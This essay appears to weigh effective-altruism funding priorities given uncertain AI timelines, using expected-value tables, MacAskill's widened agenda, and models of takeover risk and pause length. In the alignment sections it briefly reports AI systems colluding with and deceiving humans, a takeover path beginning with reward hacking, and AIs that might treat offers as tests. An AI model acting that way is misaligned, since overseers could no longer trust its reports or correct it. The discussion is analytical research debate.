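| Chance of transformative AI within ten years | AI makes the project worthless (k = 0) | Project keeps 0.3 | AI raises its value to 1.5 |
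|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.45 |

One commenter offered the critics of undercutting a milder version of the claim they were attacking. On this version, transformative AI cuts the expected value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90 per cent rather than making it useless, which could still justify moving a lot of money into AI. The commenter suggested that work on factory farming might keep 30 per cent of its value. The table shows that this version still depends on AI arriving soon. With a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI within the ten years, a 50 per cent cut is possible only if AI makes the project completely worthless. A 90 per cent cut requires at least a 90 per cent chance. Someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's figures and treats AGI as the event that matters would cut the project's expected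 value by at most about 20 per cent. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts could reasonably hold the milder claim.

The critics agreed that the chance of AI solving a problem can take "chunks" out of the expected value of many projects, but they rejected even a gentler general rule because AI can also make a project more valuable. Their reply is arithmetically correct, since the right-hand column is above 1 in every row, but they did not estimate how many projects belong in that column. A funder who cannot explain how AI would make a particular project more valuable should probably discount it, and more heavily the later its benefits come.

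Where the money should go also depends on how projects compared before the discount. If a project outside AI did twice as much good per dollar as the best AI project, multiplying its value by 0.65 would leave it 1.3 times as good, while multiplying by 0.3 would leave it 0.6 times as good. The AI project's value depends on timelines too, because safety research can go out of date.

### Betting on an early arrival

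Some people accept that AI may not arrive soon but argue that longtermists should act as if it will. Each person working now makes a large difference if AI comes soon, because few people will have had time to prepare. If it comes late, many others will join the work, and better-informed people will redo what is done today. They conclude that early arrival should get more weight in planning than its probability alone would give it.

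The argument depends on how much more good a project can do if AI arrives soon than if it doesn't. One project might help only if AI arrives within five years, and another only if it doesn't. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives by then, the first project is the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good, if it helps, as the second would if it helps. At 50 per cent, it only has to do more good.

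MacAskill doubts that people have the most leverage in worlds where transformative AI arrives early. If it arrives later, a movement has more time to grow. A movement growing at 25 per cent a year would double in about three years and be nine times as large in ten. People would also know more by then and make better decisions, and longtermists would still have something distinctive to contribute because their values would still differ from other people's. A very early transition would be harder to steer because it would be chaotic, with people "flying blind". He adds that the chaos would leave more room for other serious mistakes, so the future would probably be worth less even if humanity avoided an existential catastrophe.

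His last point supports both sides, since a future in which more can go wrong also gives people more to prevent. The point about steering is stronger, because the argument for betting on early worlds assumes that people can do a lot in them. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines seriously, has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. Anyone who agrees would expect most alignment projects to achieve little in that world, and would have more reason to try to delay superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues draw that conclusion and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A successful campaign for a pause would lengthen the timeline, and the health research and the work on institutions would regain much of their value. People who campaign for a pause therefore have a reason to want that work to continue.

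Whether it makes sense to bet on short timelines also depends on the person. MacAskill gives the example of a 20-year-old university student who needs three years of training before contributing to AI safety. Someone who started in 2025 could begin work in 2028, too late to do much in the shortest timelines, where extra safety researchers matter most. One commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a first-year student, estimated a 25 per cent chance of AI that can do AI research by itself by 2040, and a 50 per cent chance by 2060. The student preferred to plan for the later dates but proposed switching quickly to AI safety if even cautious superforecasters came to expect AGI before 2040. Their median forecast is 2047, so that condition has not yet been met.

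MacAskill, who focuses on AI himself, sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not come within ten years, even after companies have increased spending on AI by as much as the economy allows. Much recent progress has come from that growth in spending, so once it ends, the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall sharply. If the chance were 8 per cent a year for the next ten years and 2 per cent a year afterwards, there would be a 43 per cent chance that better-than-human AI had not arrived after ten years. The average remaining wait would then be fifty years, compared with about twelve if the chance had stayed at 8 per cent. Longtermists who had closed every programme outside AI would have to rebuild them. MacAskill wants effective altruism to be able to cope with that outcome, and regards his own focus on AI as a plan for about five years, after which he will reassess.

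Mowshowitz reaches a similar view from shorter timelines. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Few projects could pass both tests, but a funder can fund some that would help within a year and others that would matter in 2045.

Betting on AI could also make sense for animal advocates, even if AI were decades away. One commenter suggested that because it is so hard to persuade people to stop eating animals, the future without transformative AI looks so bad for animals that advocates should plan mainly for futures with it. This bet requires that advocates can influence how AI treats animals, and it could fail badly if AI mainly made factory farming cheaper.

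### Which readings need AI to come soon

Undercutting is the reading that needs short timelines, and how short depends on how soon the project pays off. After AI is invented, it also has to spread fast enough to change the project's own field, unless it causes a catastrophe that makes the project irrelevant.

AI can still outweigh other longtermist causes if it arrives later. Greaves and MacAskill compared AI with pandemics using the risk of catastrophe over the whole century, so their comparison does not depend on AI arriving within ten years, only on work done now being useful when it does arrive. If AI is forty years away, a donor who agrees that it is the largest risk might do better to invest the money and pay later researchers, who will know what kind of system they have to make safe.

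The mediation reading requires only that AI come eventually, provided that what people settle during the transition then lasts. A reform of the courts could affect the far future through a transition in 2030 or one in 2130, if the reform itself lasted until then. A late transition would make the reading harder to use, though, because nobody can say much about how a reform now would affect negotiations over AI a century later. A longer wait also gives other catastrophes more time to happen, which makes preventing them more valuable.

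Reframing can hold without transformative AI. Another commenter on the same post cited at least two evaluations of AI tutoring in African countries that found very large effects, and asked whether they should change how much donors favour education. Someone replied that chatbots are quite different from the AGI that safety researchers worry about, borrowing a comparison from *AI Snake Oil*, an earlier book by Narayanan and Kapoor, in which people have only the word "vehicle" for both cars and spacecraft and so talk past each other. The post's writer agreed that the two differ but needed only the more limited claim that AI will change the world significantly and fairly soon, and suggested that education funders consider what they would do if AI teachers became better than every human teacher. Someone deciding whether to fund a ten-year teacher-training programme has to consider that possibility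 even if they expect no superintelligence this century.

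## Whether widening the AI agenda weakens work on alignment

An education funder who starts planning for AI teachers takes nobody away from alignment research. But in October 2025 MacAskill proposed that the effective altruism movement take on the mission of making the transition to a society with AGI go well, and send people into problems that neither alignment nor the movement's traditional causes cover. Anyone who sees AI takeover as the main danger can object that those people should be working on alignment.

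### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill would replace the movement's five main causes with an illustrative list of sixteen. AI safety, engineered pandemics, global health and factory farming stay on the list. The additions include the character of AI systems, their welfare and rights, persuasion by AI, AI-assisted coups, preserving democracy, and governing space.

He also suggested roughly how the movement should divide its effort. At least 30 per cent of its teaching material would cover problems outside its traditional causes, and about half of its public debate online would be about the transition. About 15 per cent of its people would work mainly on the newer problems at first, rising to 30 per cent or more, and at least half would be open to moving into them within a few years.

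He mainly argues that the problems AGI raises outside technical alignment and biological risk matter, taken together, at least as much as those two, and that far fewer people work on them. Training programmes steadily bring recruits into AI safety, where a starting job can pay about $1 million a year including shares, but there is almost no such route into most of the newer problems. He concludes that someone who goes into one of them will generally do more good than an additional technical safety researcher. He therefore accepts that some of these people would otherwise have worked on alignment.

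MacAskill concedes that the case may look very weak to anyone who thinks AI takeover is very likely, because on that view almost nothing else matters. But he says that several people who rate the risk much higher than he does still agree, to varying degrees, that the other problems are important.

His February 2026 poll gives his view limited support. He offered it to Hutchinson as some evidence that longtermists' priorities were shifting. Its 16 respondents ranked the concentration of human power above misaligned AI, but they ranked several of his other additions below biological risk: AI character, the wellbeing and rights of AI systems, space governance, and acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices). The question asked them to imagine a highly capable person who could work productively on any of the nine areas, but productive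 work may be hard in the newer ones.

### What the next dollar would do

A field can be less important than alignment and still be the better place for the next dollar. Suppose that a field's benefits grow with the logarithm of its resources, so that each doubling of its budget adds the same amount. If w is the importance of the field and R is its resources, then

benefit = w × ln(R)

benefit of one more dollar = w / R

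Suppose alignment matters three times as much as preventing a small group from seizing power and already gets twenty times the money. If the value of the next dollar is a field's importance divided by its funding, that dollar is worth 3/20, or 0.15, in alignment and 1 in the other field, so it does about 6.7 times as much good in the other field. If alignment matters 100 times as much, the next dollar is worth 100/20, or 5, in alignment and still 1 in the other field. The next dollar is worth the same in both when the ratio of their importance equals the ratio of their funding.

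MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentration of power. On this model, a narrow focus on alignment is right only if alignment is at least 10 to 100 times as important as preventing such concentration.

How important it is depends mostly on the chance of takeover, p. Suppose that a takeover would destroy all the value of the future. Suppose also that, without one, there is a 10 per cent chance that a small group seizes power for good and wastes 90 per cent of the value, an expected loss of 9 per cent. The future is then worth (1 − p) × 0.91 of its full value. Preventing takeover for certain would add 0.91 × p, and preventing the seizure of power for certain would add 0.09 × (1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

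importance of alignment relative to the other field = 10.1 × p / (1 − p)

The last three columns of the results table show how much the next dollar achieves against the concentration of power, divided by what it achieves in alignment.

| Chance of takeover | Relative importance of alignment | Alignment has 10 times the resources | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 19 | 38 | 188 |
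| 25% | 3.4 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 91 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

With these made-up figures for a seizure of power, if alignment has 10 times the resources, the next dollar is better spent on alignment when the chance of takeover is above about 50 per cent. If alignment has 100 times the resources, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. The model therefore supports both MacAskill's proposal and his concession.

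The results would favour the newer field even more if an AI takeover left some of the future's value intact. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* starts from the view that AI systems will probably be more ethical than people. It then points out that the fair comparison is between the kinds of people and AI that would seize power, and that this makes AI look worse, because we know that most humans at least value things such as happiness and friendship. If the future kept half its value under AI, alignment's relative importance at a 25 per cent chance of takeover would fall from 3.4 to 1.5.

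### Weaknesses in the comparison

If returns are logarithmic, the first dollars spent in a neglected field look enormously valuable, but they may be wasted if the field has no organisations or experienced staff. One commenter on MacAskill's proposal thought work on AI character or the moral status of AI was about as important as AI safety, but would not want most people to go into it. New fields offer little mentorship and few ways of telling whether work is any good, so newcomers could easily achieve nothing or set the field off in a bad direction. The few people with the judgement to do this work well would also do excellent work on safety, so moving them would be a large loss to safety. The commenter also suspected that effective altruists overrate philosophical problems because they enjoy them.

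MacAskill accepts part of this. He says the newer fields can absorb far fewer people than AI safety, and compares them with work on AI takeover and biological risk in about 2014. He expects a few people to build organisations and find useful projects, while most go into other careers and keep the option of switching. That would take few people away from alignment in the short run.

His estimate of resources also counts only two communities. Another commenter objected that AI ethicists and others outside effective altruism have long worked on some of these problems, including AI's effects on democracy. A full count would include them and the courts, journalists and civil liberties groups that resist abuses of power. It would also include AI companies' spending on alignment, so the ratio could move either way. The narrower problem of a small group using advanced AI to seize lasting control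 does look neglected. *Extreme power concentration* lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, the writer's own organization, as the main groups working on it. It adds that most people agree the problem is large but many don't know what to do about it.

That uncertainty matters because the model assumes that doubling either budget solves the same fraction of its problem. Forethought admits that it is much less clear how to improve the future beyond survival, and that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here". It replies that AI safety and biological risk also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people's efforts made them tractable. One reader asked whether those efforts have made the world any safer. If they haven't, a field can grow without solving its problem, and that risk applies to alignment as well as to the newer fields.

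### When takeover looks very likely

People who expect AI takeover have an argument for focusing narrowly on alignment. *Aligning the Aligners* favours work on what happens after alignment, but it grants that the value of improving that future must be multiplied by the chance of reaching it. If that chance is one in a million, the work is worth almost nothing.

Ord answered that even a 90 per cent chance of takeover is not enough to justify a narrow focus on preventing it. Suppose there is also a 90 per cent chance that, if humanity avoids takeover, it squanders most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a very good future is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Solving either problem completely raises it to 10 per cent. Halving both dangers raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent, and would probably be easier.

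MacAskill replied that he had been thinking of someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of avoiding takeover and expects to lose only half the future's value if it is avoided. For that person the future is worth 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent of its potential. Eliminating the risk of takeover raises this to 50 per cent, and halving both the risk and the loss raises it to 0.55 × 0.75, or 41 per cent. He still preferred a mixed strategy, since nobody is likely to eliminate the risk of takeover.

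It is fairer to compare the strategies given the same amount of work. Suppose that every halving of a danger costs the same, and that there is money for two. In MacAskill's example, the first halving should go to the risk of takeover, because that raises the value of the future to 27.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent from halving the other losses. The second should go to the other losses, because that raises the value to about 41 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent from halving the risk of takeover again. Even this pessimist should therefore start with takeover and then widen the agenda, unless work on the other losses is harder.

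The strongest defence of a narrow focus in the discussion came from a commenter called RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. He thinks takeover is more likely than MacAskill does, but says that isn't why he disagrees. He believes superintelligence almost necessarily means people will no longer steer the future, whether the result is good or bad. On this view, democratic institutions and the character of today's AIs matter only if they help people build a friendly superintelligence. He also thinks futures between the extremes are unlikely, so there is little left to fix once people have a friendly superintelligence. He first said he gave little weight to losing between 10 and 99.99 per cent of the future's value, then lowered the upper figure to 90 per cent after a conversation with a friend.

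If he is right, a narrow focus on alignment makes sense even without a high chance of takeover. If the expected loss after avoiding takeover is 1 per cent instead of 9, alignment is 33 times as important as the other work at a 25 per cent chance of takeover. But his main premise is the point in dispute, and he stated it there without arguing for it. An obedient superintelligence could leave its owner in control, and an owner who wasted 99 per cent of the future would fit his own description of a nearly binary outcome. Preventing that would take work on laws, company governance and the instructions developers give their systems, even though it could reasonably be called a failure to build a friendly AI. A second commenter thought several of these problems were more urgent than extra alignment work, but would find the narrow view more convincing if AI were going to leap to superintelligence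 before giving people any useful help.

RobertM also makes an exception for the welfare of animals after superintelligence. His organisation builds AI tools for better reasoning and coordination, which are on MacAskill's list, but he does this work to improve the odds of survival. The disagreement is therefore partly about which projects count as AI safety, and a funder could support those tools either as AI safety or as part of MacAskill's agenda.

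### Has alignment become easier?

Evidence that alignment is easier than people feared would strengthen the case for a wider agenda, because that case depends heavily on the chance of takeover. Hutchinson reports that some longtermists have changed their priorities partly because alignment now looks easier. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all, but language models have turned out to understand them reasonably well.

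A system can understand a goal without pursuing it, though, and one that deceives people may understand them very well. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety as chief scientist of Redwood Research. They discussed recent incidents of AIs colluding and deceiving humans, and a path to takeover that starts from reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success.

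Deceiving people once does not show that an AI system wants to rule them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives are a real problem in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but argues that researchers do not have to build such a system. They need AI of intermediate ability that is safe enough to help with further safety work, even if its motives are imperfect. Deception weakens this argument somewhat, since researchers would have to trust the help they get, but people can restrict and retrain these weaker systems in ways they could not with a superintelligence.

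Michael Dickens, who has been involved in effective altruism since 2012, is much gloomier. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), he compares today's effort with the Apollo programme and finds no resemblance. He says that AI companies invest more than 100 times as much in making AI capable as in making it safe, and that every company with an alignment plan intends to use AI to carry it out. Cryptographers typically spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it, and he sees nothing comparable for AI. He also notes that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause development under certain conditions. He cannot see how the risk of extinction could be below 25 per cent on the present course, and he guesses that it is 80 per cent if people build superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

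Most of Dickens's evidence concerns how carefully companies work, so it shows that they are badly prepared if alignment is hard, but not that it is hard. He admits that he made many strong claims with little justification. A commenter noted that a probability of "doom" need not be a probability of extinction. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die from one at 11 per cent, and he gave a much lower chance of extinction. But the companies' confidence is no better supported than Dickens's claims. In the discussion of *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, one participant calls the belief that alignment will happen by default a minority opinion, and says that even well-informed people collectively don't know how hard alignment is.

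Dickens says that many people who worry about AI put the risk of extinction between 5 and 25 per cent. If their estimates of takeover are similar, the first two rows of the table apply, and the next dollar should go to the newer fields, provided people can find useful work to do in them. At Dickens's own estimate of 80 per cent, it should go to alignment unless alignment has more than about 40 times the resources. Even so, he does not conclude that everyone should do alignment research.

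*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that alignment research should come first. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give anyone by making destructive technologies easier to create. He sees a rogue AI as only one form of this danger. Much alignment work also makes AI more useful and so, in his view, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A donor who agrees with him cannot assume that moving money away from alignment makes the world less safe.

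### Work that reduces both dangers

Some projects on the wider agenda would also make AI takeover less likely. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned system would rather accept a guaranteed payment than gamble on seizing power.

He considers an AI with an even chance of taking over a world economy that he values at about a quadrillion dollars. If the AI values every dollar equally, it would need a guaranteed $500 trillion to match the gamble. On the square-root scale used earlier for rival governments, it would need $250 trillion. But if each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to it, and failure would leave it with $1,000, it would accept $1 billion, since 10⁹ is the midpoint between 10³ and 10¹⁵ on that scale. Companies could also pay AI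 systems to reveal their own misalignment or that of other systems.

MacAskill acknowledges two difficulties with these deals. The law does not yet let people make binding contracts with AI systems, and an AI that developers test constantly may suspect that any offer is another test. He suggests having independent institutions keep the promises, and reserving a coded phrase that companies would never use deceptively. Training a system to be averse to risk is also a form of alignment, so the method is least reliable where developers have least control over a system's goals. It might still help if attitudes to risk are easier to instil than good values.

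Hutchinson cites whistleblower protection at AI companies as another measure that helps with several risks, because insiders may be the first to see an unsafe system or a plan to misuse one. Preventing coups could help indirectly. If nobody can use AI to take over a country, companies and governments have less reason to race, and a misaligned AI has fewer ambitious people it can offer power to in exchange for help.

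The two aims can also conflict. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerns the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that any superintelligence people build with present methods will kill everyone. The reply discusses the worry that people who accept this view might concentrate AI development in very few hands, making a human seizure of power more likely. It also discusses worries that they might neglect easier improvements, or give up because a ban lasting decades seems impossible.

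### Problems that research may not solve in time

Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography before turning to the philosophy of AI, objects to MacAskill's proposal for a different reason. He thinks at least one of the newer problems probably can't be solved, or reduced to an acceptable level, without pausing AI for a long time, perhaps several decades. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require understanding consciousness. AI may favour the concentration of power so strongly that no good remedy exists. Defending people against manipulation by AI may require knowing what counts as good philosophical reasoning, and similar questions about ethics and mathematics have taken decades or longer.

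He fears that a new movement will forget this. Its members' jobs, status and identities would depend on having promising solutions, and people tend to be overconfident about their own ideas. They might then find it hard to support a pause, because that would mean admitting their solutions were not ready. Dai traces his own caution to cryptography, where colleagues kept finding flaws in schemes he had thought secure, whereas errors in philosophy are not caught so quickly.

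Dickens reaches a similar conclusion in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, where he favours pausing AI over trying to solve these problems within ten years. He notes that most research agendas address only one of them, although failing at any one could be catastrophic. The case for a pause is in one way stronger for these problems than for alignment, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment and mostly ignore the others. But it is also weaker in that most people don't care much about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, and might use the extra time badly.

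One researcher on power concentration answered that he also wanted a global pause but had no idea what he personally could do to bring one about, whereas he could see some ways to reduce the danger of concentrated power. This is a good reason for him to continue his work, but a weaker reason for a funder to support it, since a funder can choose whom to pay.

### How much a short pause would achieve

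MacAskill replied to Dai that the goal should be to do as much good as possible, whether or not anyone fully solves the problems. He supports slowing AI down, especially by pausing at human level, but thinks the early months of a slowdown bring most of the benefit. If the value of time grows logarithmically, stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to achieve. He thinks returns probably diminish even faster, because a problem can't be more than completely solved and a short delay already keeps people from being taken by surprise.

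Dai answered that long pauses look better when people have to solve several problems and cannot afford to fail at any of them. He offered this function as an example:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is f. With no pause, f is 50 per cent, and every ten years of pause halves the chance of failure. For four such independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is f⁴.

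| Length of pause | One problem solved (f) | All four solved (f⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

Each extra decade adds half as much as the one before to the chance of solving one problem. For the chance of solving all four, the first extra decade adds 25 percentage points, the second 27 and the third 19. Each extra year adds more than the last until year ten, then less. This supports Dai's claim that returns need not fall from the start, though they don't rise by much either. A one-year pause would raise the chance of solving all four from 6.3 to 8.1 per cent, which is a small gain in percentage points but a relative increase of nearly a third.

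The pace of progress matters more to this dispute than the shape of the curve. Even on Dai's curve for a single problem, where returns fall throughout, going from ten years to twenty is worth over seven times as much as going from six months to a year, because he assumes the chance of failure takes ten years to halve. If it halved every ten months, the rows of the table would stand for pauses of 0, 10, 20 and 30 months, and the 30-month pause would give a 77 per cent chance of solving all four problems.

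MacAskill has some reason to expect the faster pace, since AI systems would do much of the research. He wants people to prepare the systems for this work early and to make sure that leaders listen to the results. Dai doubts that this would work for philosophical problems. Because nobody can grade the answers reliably, it may be easier for AI to impress people than to be right. Deferral would then fail even if AI arrived in time. He later observed that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because philosophy and strategy don't have to wait for experiments. If no pause happens, he would prioritize getting good strategic advice from AI over getting its help with philosophy.

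Dai also valued long pauses for two reasons that the formula leaves out. Researchers might find ways to enhance human intelligence, so that each new generation could work on the problems much faster. A society also gains a great deal from the last bit of progress that makes it wise enough to make one crucial decision well, such as when to resume AI development.

In April 2026 Dickens argued from MacAskill's own position that if a pause at human level is desirable, governments need an international agreement, clear limits on what developers may build, and ways to enforce them, such as tracking the specialised chips that AI runs on. Almost nobody is working on these things, and Dickens thinks they deserve at least the same priority as the best of MacAskill's new causes. A pause is not among the sixteen. Adding it would partly address Dai's worry, because people who joined the movement would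 learn from the start that their research might not be enough.
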